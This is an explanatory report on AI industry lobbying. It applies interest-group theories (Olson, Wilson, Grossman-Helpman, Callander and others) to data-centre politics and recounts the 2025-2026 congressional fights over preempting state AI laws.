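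Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large developers from a law requiring tests for dangerous abilities, because it already runs such tests and complying would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. But some of its requests could be expensive for Anthropic itself. In July 2026, weeks after export controls had forced some of its models offline, the company still argued that governments should ultimately be able to slow or block the release of seriously dangerous models. A company that only wanted to hurt competitors at little cost to itself would be unlikely to make that a top priority.

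Chip policy gives developers a clearer commercial motive than safety law does. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against "distillation", in which one developer trains its model on answers from another developer's model. These measures would reduce Nvidia's sales and hinder Chinese developers, while Anthropic would give up very little. Anthropic's stated reason is national security, and it may well be sincere, but the measures also serve its commercial interests.

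### How data centres create allies

AI companies agree most easily with suppliers that have no particular interest in how AI models behave. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, co-chaired by former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former congressman Garret Graves, includes developers, an oil company and a power company. Its members can all support faster permits, more power plants and new transmission lines, though they may disagree about testing models or paying for copyrighted books.

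Electric utilities have perhaps the strongest reason to join. State regulators usually let a utility charge customers enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on the money its shareholders invest in plants and wires. If a utility spends $2 billion to serve new data centres, borrows half and may earn 10% on the rest, its shareholders would receive about $100 million in the first year and slightly less each year after that as the assets depreciate. American electricity demand had barely grown for well over a decade, so many utilities had few reasons to build. A single data centre that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses as much power as roughly 800,000 American homes.

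Other industries earn money at different stages of building and running data centres. Gas producers sell more fuel, and pipeline companies can build power plants themselves, as Williams is doing for Meta in Ohio. ExxonMobil has planned a gas-fired plant to supply data centres. Construction companies and members of building unions get years of work. Investment firms such as Blackstone, which owns the data-centre company QTS, collect rent from the finished buildings.

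A company that might otherwise have ignored AI policy, or worried about what AI would do to its own business, can come to depend on AI spending. Its help with lobbying is valuable. A local power company, for example, often knows state legislators far better than an AI developer from California does, and can point to jobs in their districts. Leading the Future seems to have recognised this, since in mid-October its network began running advertisements through a separate super PAC, Building the Future, which supports data centres.

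A utility that supports data centres won't necessarily side with AI companies on every AI rule. A law requiring OpenAI to publish its safety tests, for example, wouldn't affect Duke Energy's profits unless it slowed data centre construction, so power companies probably wouldn't lobby hard over it.

Suppliers also disagree with AI companies over who should cover the cost when a utility builds lines for a data centre that never opens or later leaves. AEP Ohio, a utility based in Columbus, wanted data centres' business without that risk. It asked its state regulator to make large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Technology companies objected that the terms singled them out, but the regulator approved the main ones in July 2025.

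Other electricity customers object most when the costs reach their own bills. In the PJM power market, which includes Ohio, suppliers are paid to promise that they will have enough capacity available. In a 2024 auction, the cost of one year's promises rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. The market's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the new total to existing and expected data centres. Households, shops and factories paid the extra money to the owners of power plants.

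The objectors include large companies as well as residents. Walmart and a group of industrial electricity users joined Ohio's consumer advocate in supporting a settlement with AEP Ohio on stricter terms for data centres. Walmart uses AI and lobbies on it in Washington, but it also needs electricity for thousands of shops. A boom in gas-fired power could hurt chemical makers in two ways, because many of them use gas as both a fuel and a raw material. Public opposition extends beyond electricity bills, and voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026.

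## Why might a few AI firms outweigh many affected firms?

A few AI developers might outweigh thousands of other businesses because each developer has enough at stake to pay for a lobbying campaign alone, while each of the other businesses is better off letting someone else pay. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about interest groups in 1965. Applied to AI, it explains why small firms rarely appear in lobbying records. It is much less useful for explaining what banks, hospitals and manufacturers do, because applying it to them means assuming they want limits on AI companies. They do lobby on AI, but they mostly don't ask for such limits.

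### When lobbying alone pays

People often assume that firms with a shared interest will act together to pursue it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, showed that this doesn't follow, even if every firm is rational and they all agree on what they want. A favourable law is a collective good, meaning that everyone in the group gets the benefit whether or not they helped to pay for it. A firm that pays for a campaign bears the whole cost and receives only its own share of the gain. It will therefore lobby alone only if

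its stake × the change in the odds > the cost of the campaign.

Suppose a proposed AI rule would cost five developers $2 billion each and would be worth $2 million each to 10,000 other firms. A campaign for or against the rule costs $20 million and changes its chance of passing by 5 percentage points.

| | Developers | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 5 | 10,000 |
| Stake of each firm | $2 billion | $2 million |
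| Total stake | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected gain to each firm from a campaign | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Worth paying $20 million for alone? | Yes | No |

Any one of the AI developers would gain more from a lobbying campaign than the whole campaign costs. No single firm on the other side would, so legislators hear only from the developers, even though the other firms together have twice as much at stake.

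A levy of $2,000 on each of the 10,000 firms would raise the $20 million and give each firm an expected gain of $100,000. But if payment were voluntary, a firm that kept its $2,000 would get almost the same benefit from the other firms' payments. If each payment adds equally to the campaign's effect, one firm's $2,000 raises the odds by 0.0005 percentage points, which is worth $10 to that firm. Every firm therefore has the same reason to free ride, leaving the others to pay, so nobody runs the campaign.

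Free riding affects the developers too, since each would prefer a rival to pay. Olson showed that small groups usually get some of what they want but spend less than would be best for the group. If five developers have equal stakes, each stops spending once another dollar would bring it less than a dollar, even though that dollar might still bring the group almost $5. One of 10,000 firms with equal stakes would spend a dollar only if it brought the group at least $10,000.

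The example assumes that the 10,000 firms are equal, but firms in real industries differ in size. A firm with a $1 billion stake would expect to gain $50 million from the same campaign and could pay for it alone, and the small firms would benefit without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The economist Matilde Bombardini notes that industries whose firms differ more in size get more protection from imports, which fits Olson's theory. The theory therefore predicts that small businesses outside the AI sector will stay silent, and that a few very large ones may end up lobbying for everyone in their position. Walmart, for example, lobbies on AI in its own right.

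### How associations get around free riding

A large group can still act if it uses selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. Some unions make membership compulsory. Trade associations rely more on rewards, such as industry statistics, credit references on customers, help with collecting bills and technical advice. Firms join for these services, and the association can spend part of their dues on lobbying, in effect collecting the $2,000 levy without having to persuade anyone that the campaign is worth the money.

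Lobbying through an existing organisation is also much cheaper than creating one. The bank and hospital associations that wrote to the White House about AI in 2025 had members, offices and lobbyists long before ChatGPT was released. Adding AI to their work cost them little, which probably explains some of the growth in AI lobbying outside the technology industry.

Associations work best for single industries. Olson cites a list of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. In a group that small, everyone notices who isn't paying. Business as a whole is far too large for members to keep track of each other this way, and Olson thought this weakened the two organisations that claimed to represent it, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. Both relied heavily on very large companies. About 5% of the manufacturers' association's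 members supplied about half of its money, and the Chamber sold special memberships to big businesses. These details are more than sixty years old, but a broad association today may still depend on its largest members and give their views extra weight.

By this reasoning, the few developers covered by a law on testing the most capable models should be able to fight it more easily than deployers could fight a law covering every company that uses AI. Colorado's law is a counterexample, because it covered deployers in many industries and their associations still helped to get it rewritten.

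### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson's theory is about whether a group can organise. The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked how politics differs when one side, both sides or neither side has a concentrated interest. He distinguished four kinds of politics in a 1980 book, which DeLong reviews in *Models of Regulation* (1982). Political scientists have used the scheme widely since, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012). The older examples in the table come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, and the AI examples are this report's own illustrations.

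| Kind of politics | Benefits | Costs | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | River and harbour works | A tax break for data centres |
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | Closing a tax loophole | Safety duties for the largest developers |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Telecommunications rules | Payment for training on copyrighted works |
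| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Higher welfare payments | A duty to tell people when AI helps decide about them |

An industry does best in client politics, because each taxpayer loses too little to object. The invented example is a case of entrepreneurial politics, where a rule usually needs a politician who takes up the cause of people with no lobby, as Scott Wiener did in California with SB 1047. In interest-group politics, both sides can pay for lobbyists, so neither wins easily. That is roughly what happened in Britain, where rights holders and developers each blocked part of what the other wanted.

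DeLong cites another reviewer, the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who objects that often nobody knows who will gain or lose from a policy. This is a particular problem with AI. A translation agency might lose most of its customers to AI or use it to double its profits, and until it knows which, it can't tell whether it would gain from restrictions.

*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on interest groups, makes a different criticism, that who bears the costs is partly a result of politics and so can't fully explain it. Colorado's legislators, for instance, moved some duties from deployers to developers during negotiations. The chapter therefore sorts issues by whether each side is organised, which also describes Colorado better. Wilson's scheme would class a law on notices and explanations as majoritarian, with little organised lobbying on either side, but the state's AI law drew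 heavy lobbying from many industries.

### How much does being organised count?

Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, built a model that puts a size on the advantage of being organised. They wrote about tariffs, but the reasoning extends to any rule that helps some groups at the expense of others. In the model, a government tries to maximise

political contributions + *a* × public welfare,

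where *a* is how much it values a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If *a* is 10, the government would give up $10 in contributions to save the public $1.

Suppose a decision is worth $1 to an organised firm. The government values that dollar at *a*, because the firm is part of the public. The firm would also contribute up to $1 to get the decision, and the government values the contribution at 1. The government therefore gives the firm's dollar a weight of 1 + *a*, but gives an unorganised firm's dollar a weight of only *a*, because that firm makes no contribution.

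In the invented example, the rule would cost the organised developers $10 billion and bring the unorganised firms $20 billion. The government blocks it if 10(1 + *a*) is more than 20*a*, which is true when *a* is below 1. More generally, a rule that costs organised firms money and benefits unorganised ones will pass only if its benefit is more than 1 + 1/*a* times its cost.

Economists have estimated *a* from governments' trade policies. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, estimated it for 54 countries using tariffs in 28 industries between 1988 and 2000. Goldberg and Maggi (1997) estimated it for the United States using trade protection in 1983. The last column of the table applies the formula to some of these estimates.

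| Country | Estimate of *a* | Benefit needed for each $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 0.06 | $17.67 |
| Bangladesh | 0.16 | $7.25 |
| India | 2.72 | $1.37 |
| Malaysia | 3.13 | $1.32 |
| United States (1983) | 50 to 88 | $1.01 to $1.02 |

If the American estimate applied to AI, organised developers could block only rules whose benefits barely exceeded their costs. Gawande and colleagues think estimates this high are unrealistic for most countries, and in their results only economies with almost no tariffs, such as Hong Kong and Singapore, score above 50. But even an *a* of 10 would give organised firms an advantage of just 10%, so the five developers' campaign against a rule whose benefits were twice its costs would fail.

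Lobbyists may have more room to persuade officials about AI rules than about tariffs. Economists can estimate fairly well what a tariff costs consumers, but officials often have little idea what an AI rule would cost or prevent. A developer might therefore do better by persuading them that the rule is harmful than by contributing to their campaigns. Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, describe their move towards studying this kind of influence. An industry knows more about itself than officials do, but they have to be wary of its advice because it has a stake in the decision.

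Their later model also includes voters. It predicts that political parties will give more weight to public welfare when more voters understand the issue, and less when advertising is effective on voters who don't. It also predicts that interest groups will usually give to both parties, as the AI campaign network Leading the Future did in 2026.

### A race between regulators and the industry

These theories mostly take each side's power as given. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) argues that the AI industry's power grows while governments are still learning which rules they need. Legislators could impose good rules on a familiar technology before its industry became strong, but many of AI's harms appear only when people use it widely, so officials learn faster when the industry grows faster. By the time they know which rules to impose, the industry may be strong enough to block them.

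Callander lists four sources of an industry's political power: the number of voters in its firms and supply chain, where those voters are, public sympathy, and money. AI developers had money early on. Data centres have since brought them allies among utilities, construction workers and local suppliers, in places where no developer has an office. But the public seems to have become less sympathetic, at least on data centres. An industry's growth can create opponents as well as allies, and Callander's account barely covers the opponents.

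Callander also expects established developers to use their power against newcomers by lobbying for technical standards that favour their own methods. Newcomers would then have a reason to copy those methods, and better ones might go untried. This is still a prediction, and California's safety bills, for example, applied to developers based on cost, computing power and revenue, and didn't favour one technical approach.

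One remedy is to give authority over AI to a specific agency early, before the industry can influence the choice. Legislation would protect the agency from some political pressure, though the industry might still win it over. The other is to keep money, jobs and public sympathy from building up in the same companies, perhaps by separating firms that build models from firms that sell applications. Callander hopes that AI companies would then compete politically as well as commercially, and reveal more of what they know about the technology. People at rival developers paid for opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections, so something like this political competition has happened without the separation.

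The argument is plausible but largely untested. Callander's chapter gives no data on AI lobbying, and the volume's *Introduction*, by Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, lists lobbying spending among the data that researchers still need. The EU offers a partial test. It adopted binding duties for general-purpose models in 2024, when the industry was much smaller, and those duties remained in place after the 2026 revision delayed or relaxed many others. This is consistent with Callander's advice to act early, but one case can't show how much the timing mattered.

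### Why don't more incumbents ask for restrictions?

The theory in Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2002) implies that incumbents that expect to lose from AI should lobby harder than AI developers. The paper offers an explanation for why governments give so much help to declining industries such as textiles and steel. When a growing industry wins a favour, the extra profit attracts new competitors, who compete it away. A declining industry attracts few newcomers because a new steel mill, for example, would probably never earn back what it cost to build. The existing firms can keep what they win, so they have more reason to lobby. AI development is a partial exception, since very few newcomers can afford to train a leading model.

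Publishers, record labels and truck drivers have behaved much as this theory predicts, but most other incumbents haven't. There are at least five possible reasons, and several could apply to the same firm.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Firms want restrictions and ask for them when asking is cheap | Good for small firms' absence, poor for firms' stated positions |
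| Gains from using AI | Firms ask for easier use of AI and more reliable suppliers | Good |
| Fear of deployer duties | Firms object less when duties move to developers | Good in Colorado, poor in California |
| Doubt about the threat | Firms start lobbying once they see losses | Some support, but hard to test |
| Shared associations | Broad associations side with AI companies more than single-industry ones do | Some support |

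Free riding can explain why a firm doesn't pay for lobbying, but not why a firm that speaks up asks for lighter rules. Filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, and in the EU's 2020 consultation businesses outside technology wanted rules only about as strict as those technology companies wanted. By contrast, thousands of artists and writers sent template letters about copyright. If many small businesses badly wanted restrictions on AI, some sign of it should have turned up in consultations like these. But firms may have changed their minds since 2020.

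Businesses' gains from using AI explain their positions better. A bank may worry that an AI company will one day take its customers, but it can use AI to detect fraud now. Such a firm would ask for fewer obstacles and for suppliers it can trust. American hospitals made similar requests. They asked to keep existing health law and to have binding security standards for AI vendors, although they were answering a question about rules that hinder AI.

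The best evidence that deployers fear duties of their own comes from Colorado. The hospital association there first sought amendments to the state's AI law, then supported it after legislators narrowed it and shifted part of the liability to developers. But that fear can't explain why the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047, which put no duties on ordinary deployers, or why European manufacturers signed letters against duties on model makers. Fear of losing access to the best models may explain those cases better.

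Doubt about the threat could keep even a well-organised industry from lobbying. If one of the 10,000 firms in the example thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI will cost it $2 million, its expected loss is $200,000. A campaign that raises the chance of protection by 5 percentage points is then worth $10,000 to the firm, rather than the $100,000 it would be worth if the loss were certain.

Firms can also fail to organize because they don't know whether a rule will help or hurt them. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe an example by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Suppose 45% of workers are in an industry that a reform would help and 55% are in one that it would hurt. After the reform, 60% would be in the industry that gains, so most workers would be better off. But each worker in the losing industry has only a 15 in 55 chance of being among those who move, so the majority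 may oppose the reform. A rule on AI could fail in the same way if the firms that would benefit couldn't tell in advance that they would.

Publishers and record labels could see developers using their work and put a price on it, and they lobbied early. If other incumbents are quiet because they doubt the threat from AI, they will probably start asking for restrictions as it takes their customers. For now, it's hard to tell whether a quiet firm doubts the threat or takes it seriously and expects to adapt.

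Shared associations may explain some cases that the other explanations don't. The American Hospital Association, which represents a single industry, asked for duties on AI vendors, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include those vendors, made several requests that would mainly help vendors. In Colorado in 2024, general business groups opposed the AI bill more often than banks, hospitals or insurers did, though that may be because they have many small members. Figures on how much each member pays might help settle the question, but lobbying reports don't include them.

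Large deployers' positions therefore seem to come mostly from what they gain by using AI and what new laws would require of them. Free riding better explains the small firms that take no position. The two can reinforce each other, because if the large firms that could afford a campaign don't want restrictions, the small firms that might want them have nobody to free ride on.

### Does the side with more money win?

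Even if AI companies can organise more easily, lobbying may not get them what they want. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for about four years each. They found that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

Research on lobbying often relies on scandals or famous bills. To avoid this, Baumgartner and colleagues picked organisations at random from lobbying reports, with the most active more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. The answers ranged from trade with China to social workers' fees in nursing homes. The researchers did more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002 and identified 214 "sides", each a group of people and organisations that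 wanted the same outcome. One of the best predictors of a side's success was whether it was defending the existing policy.

The richest groups often lose, partly because most sides include both rich and poor groups, as Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*. About 40% of the advocates were government officials, and lobbying budgets don't measure their support.

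In AI disputes, the side defending the status quo often has the advantage. Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act on chip exports and lost to Nvidia, which was defending its existing right to sell abroad. British rights holders kept the copyright law they had but couldn't get a new disclosure duty. Developers that opposed SB 1047 were also defending the status quo, so their victory is weaker evidence of the power of money than it might seem. When AI companies want a new law, their opponents should have the same advantage.

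But these findings don't refute Olson. Baumgartner and colleagues drew their issues from organisations that already had lobbyists, so their sample couldn't include a demand that nobody ever lobbied for, such as that of the 10,000 firms in the invented example. According to a review of the book published by the Cato Institute, money may not bring victory but does secure a part in the contest, and the concerns of the poor are absent from Congress's agenda. The link between money and results could also be weak because groups spend most on the fights they are most likely to lose. And the absence of AI rules is partly a product of who was organised when the technology arrived.

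### When many outweigh a few

Gunnar Trumbull, a professor at Harvard Business School, challenges Olson more directly in *Strength in Numbers* (2012). He argues that diffuse groups such as consumers often get policies they want, because officials and voters see their cause as legitimate and suspect a small industry of serving itself. An industry therefore needs allies who can make its case sound like the public's. This may be one reason opponents of AI rules talk so much about start-ups and small businesses, as the U.S. Chamber does when it objects to differing state laws.

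Trumbull's argument would also help explain why companies with far more money than consumer groups still had to accept AI laws in California, Colorado and the EU. But even when a cause has legitimacy, someone still has to write amendments and attend hearings. In Colorado, unions, privacy groups and a few committed legislators did most of that work.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that an issue's salience, or how much attention the public pays to it, largely determines how much power business has over it. He studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got what they wanted when the subject was obscure, because politicians had little to gain from learning about it and relied on the managers' expertise. Managers lost much of that advantage when voters began to care. Grossman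 and Helpman likewise conclude that parties give public welfare more weight when more voters understand an issue. Gawande and colleagues found that governments gave public welfare more weight in countries where more of the population was informed.

Data centres fit Culpepper's theory well. Residents can see them and read about their effect on electricity bills, and the industry lost almost every local vote in November 2026 despite its money. Elections fit less clearly. Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores drew attention and brought its opponents money, but Bores still lost.

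Public attention can also fade between a law's passage and the writing of its detailed rules. Colorado's AI law made national news, but few voters will follow the state's current work on definitions, and a narrow definition could exempt many of the companies the law was meant to cover.

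## Who won the fight over overriding state AI laws?

The AI companies and investors that wanted Congress to override state AI laws have lost so far. Congress dropped the idea twice in 2025, and by the start of December 2026 the leading House bill was being rewritten so that stricter state laws would stay in force. But Congress hadn't passed binding rules for AI companies either, which suits many of the same companies.

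Preemption is a good test of the theory that a few firms with large stakes outweigh many people with small ones. A few companies stood to gain a lot from a single federal decision, while the benefits of state AI laws are spread over millions of people, most of whom have never heard of those laws. If the theory fully explained the outcome, the companies should have won.

### A ban with nothing to replace the state laws

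Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon, proposed a pause on state AI laws in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. In early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override state AI laws in their comments on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted to pair this with a "purely voluntary" national framework, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to override only state limits on developing models. Amazon complained about differing state laws but didn't explicitly ask for a federal override, and Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention one.

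In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but no federal rules to replace the state ones. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the ban would probably have blocked. A technology lobbyist told the publication Obsolete that Andreessen Horowitz had asked for the ban. The lobbyist said the largest companies wanted it too but feared that asking for it would look greedy.

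Budget bills like this one need only a simple majority in the Senate, instead of the usual 60 votes, but everything in them must affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to $500 million in new grants for broadband and AI. A state that took any new money and kept enforcing its AI laws would also risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband programme. The Senate's parliamentarian, who decides whether provisions meet this rule, accepted the arrangement.

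Tying the ban to broadband funding got it past the Senate's rules but turned an argument about technology into one about rural internet access. Obsolete points out that Montana and New York expected similar sums from the existing programme, but the money amounted to 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's. The threat of losing funding was therefore weakest in a rich state likely to regulate AI and strongest in rural, mostly Republican states, whose senators Cruz needed.

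### Who lobbied, and how hard

The ban was a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for it on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google (PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*). American Edge, a group that Meta has funded with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on ads.

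The opposition was much broader. It included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also lists unions, religious organisations and more than 100 groups that campaign for consumers and children.

| Group | Position on the ban | Recorded effort |
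|---|---|---|
| Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz | For | Lobbying, partly through INCOMPAS; advertisements by American Edge |
| OpenAI | For preemption in general | Submission to the White House; public statements |
| Anthropic | Against | Lobbying; a newspaper article by its chief executive |
| Other business | Few direct statements | Some represented through INCOMPAS |
| Rights holders | Unclear | Lobbying for protection of artists' likenesses |
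| Child-safety and consumer groups | Against | Joint letters, statements and calls to senators |
| Unions | Against | Statements, including one by the Teamsters' president |
| State officials | Mostly against | Letters to Congress |
| AI safety groups | Against | Legal analysis and coalition-building |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times*. The company's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $910,000 in the second, when it lobbied on the bill's AI provisions among other issues (Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025)). The White House was reportedly annoyed (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*).

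Meta's total lobbying spending fell from $8 million to $5.8 million over the same two quarters, even though the ban was one of its top priorities. But the ban's supporters clearly had enough money. Eight large technology companies, including some that sell AI, spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One.

Rights holders' position on the ban is less clear. In the second quarter, the record labels' association spent $1.9 million on lobbying and the film studios' association spent $690,000. Both lobbied on the NO FAKES Act, but the spending totals don't show what either did about the ban. The ban did threaten Tennessee's law against AI copies of people's voices, which gave musicians a powerful ally in Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from that state.

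State officials help explain why the theory failed here. The people state AI laws protect are a diffuse group, but governors, attorneys general and legislators had a concentrated stake, because the ban would have taken away some of their power. They also had staff, lawyers and access to their states' senators. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the Republican state legislator Angela Paxton objects that the ban would have undone a child-protection law she and her colleagues had just passed.

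### How a close vote became 99 to 1

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so even if all 47 members on the Democratic side voted to remove the ban, they needed four Republicans to join them, because three would produce only a tie. By late June, three Republicans, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, had asked the Republican leader to remove it.

On June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. She agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would help advance the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Politico reporting cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

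That night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work. The new text required that exempted laws not create an "undue or disproportionate burden". AI companies could have used that phrase to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to protect. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

Two allies of Trump attacked the deal from the right on the same day. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge) that the lawyer Mike Davis persuaded Steve Bannon to devote the first hour of his talk show to the ban. Davis says 3,000 people then contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon also called Blackburn, and Davis urged the White House to stay silent. Blackburn dropped the deal that evening and filed an amendment to remove the ban. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then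 backed the amendment, which gave it the 51 votes it needed. Trump made no public statement, and at about four in the morning on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Several groups claim credit. Republican staff and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible, but Blackburn's office disputes that Bannon changed her mind. Transformer gives much of the credit to AI safety groups. Both accounts could be true, because the legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to withdraw and the calls made withdrawing politically safer.

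The senators who mattered most had different objections:

| Senator | Role | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican | Proposed the amendment | Harm to children, artists and conservatives |
| Josh Hawley, Republican | Early opponent | Special treatment for large technology companies |
| Rand Paul, Republican | Early opponent | Long-standing distrust of large technology companies |
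| Susan Collins, Republican | Late supporter of the amendment | None recorded |
| Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Co-sponsored the amendment | Loss of state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and driverless cars |

Other Republicans worried about their states' existing AI laws or the broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Catastrophic risks from AI, which worry many safety groups, hardly came up in public.

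The final count greatly overstates the opposition. On Monday morning the ban seemed to have enough votes to survive, and by late evening only 51 senators were reasonably certain to vote against it. Most of the other 48 probably voted with them because the result was no longer in doubt. Neil Chilson, who supported the ban, says Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their party before the final vote on the whole bill. Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes him as calling the outcome "a really close win" for opponents. Chilson has an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but Cruz's behaviour supports his account. Cruz voted to remove his own proposal and acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

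Thom Tillis cast the single vote on the other side. According to Mowshowitz, he was voting against all amendments on principle, so his vote shows even less about support for the ban.

A few more Republicans might have defected in a real contest. Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had expressed concerns, and Davis claimed on Monday that the number of defectors was growing, so a vote somewhere in the fifties seems a fair guess. The ban might also have failed later, because the House had to approve the Senate's changes and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she would vote against it if the ban stayed in.

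Transformer argues that a narrower ban, covering only laws on extreme risks like SB 1047, would probably have passed. Blackburn was willing to accept a ban that spared child safety and artists, which supports this view. But the narrower ban would have given companies less, since most of the state laws they complained about covered subjects other than extreme risks.

### The defence bill and the executive order

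Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. An UnHerd (2025) opinion article describes technology lobbyists and the Trump administration facing opponents who included Bannon, Hawley and Paul, the Democratic governor Gavin Newsom, and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders. Trump threatened to sue states that passed AI laws and to withhold federal money from them.

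The industry also argued for preemption on economic grounds. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade association, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this, more than 90%, is extra tax revenue from forecast economic growth, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

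Congress left preemption out of the final defence bill, along with the chip-export measure that Nvidia opposed. That kept the law unchanged on both issues, which was a win for Nvidia and a loss for the supporters of preemption.

Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money not needed to build networks. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

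Butler is right that an order can't repeal a statute, but the threat of a lawsuit can still affect what a state does. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on a lawsuit against it that the Justice Department supported. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on another theory, that federal law already overrides state AI laws where the two conflict. EPIC objects that the commission has no power to preempt state law either. The lack of a ruling may suit the administration, because a state can't be sure its law is safe until a court decides.

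### The House bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn drafted a bill that would also override some state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In 2025 she had argued that Congress shouldn't block state protections until it passed federal ones, and the new draft tried to do both, so her position changed less than it appears.

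The most serious proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. On June 4, they and four colleagues from both parties published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them.

In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and pay for audits by federally licensed organisations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, that is, replace them with similar national rules. The draft would have left copyright law itself intact, but it would have overridden a California law that requires developers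 to publish summaries of their training data. Rights holders have campaigned for such disclosure for years.

The draft bill split both the industry and its opponents. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a technology trade association, objected to the audits. The American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", and the campaign group Tech Oversight complained that it would trade away state protections for nothing. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours. Republican congressman Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter".

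AI safety groups were more divided. Before the draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits but thought they didn't justify preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for the most capable models but thought preemption would make it do more harm than good.

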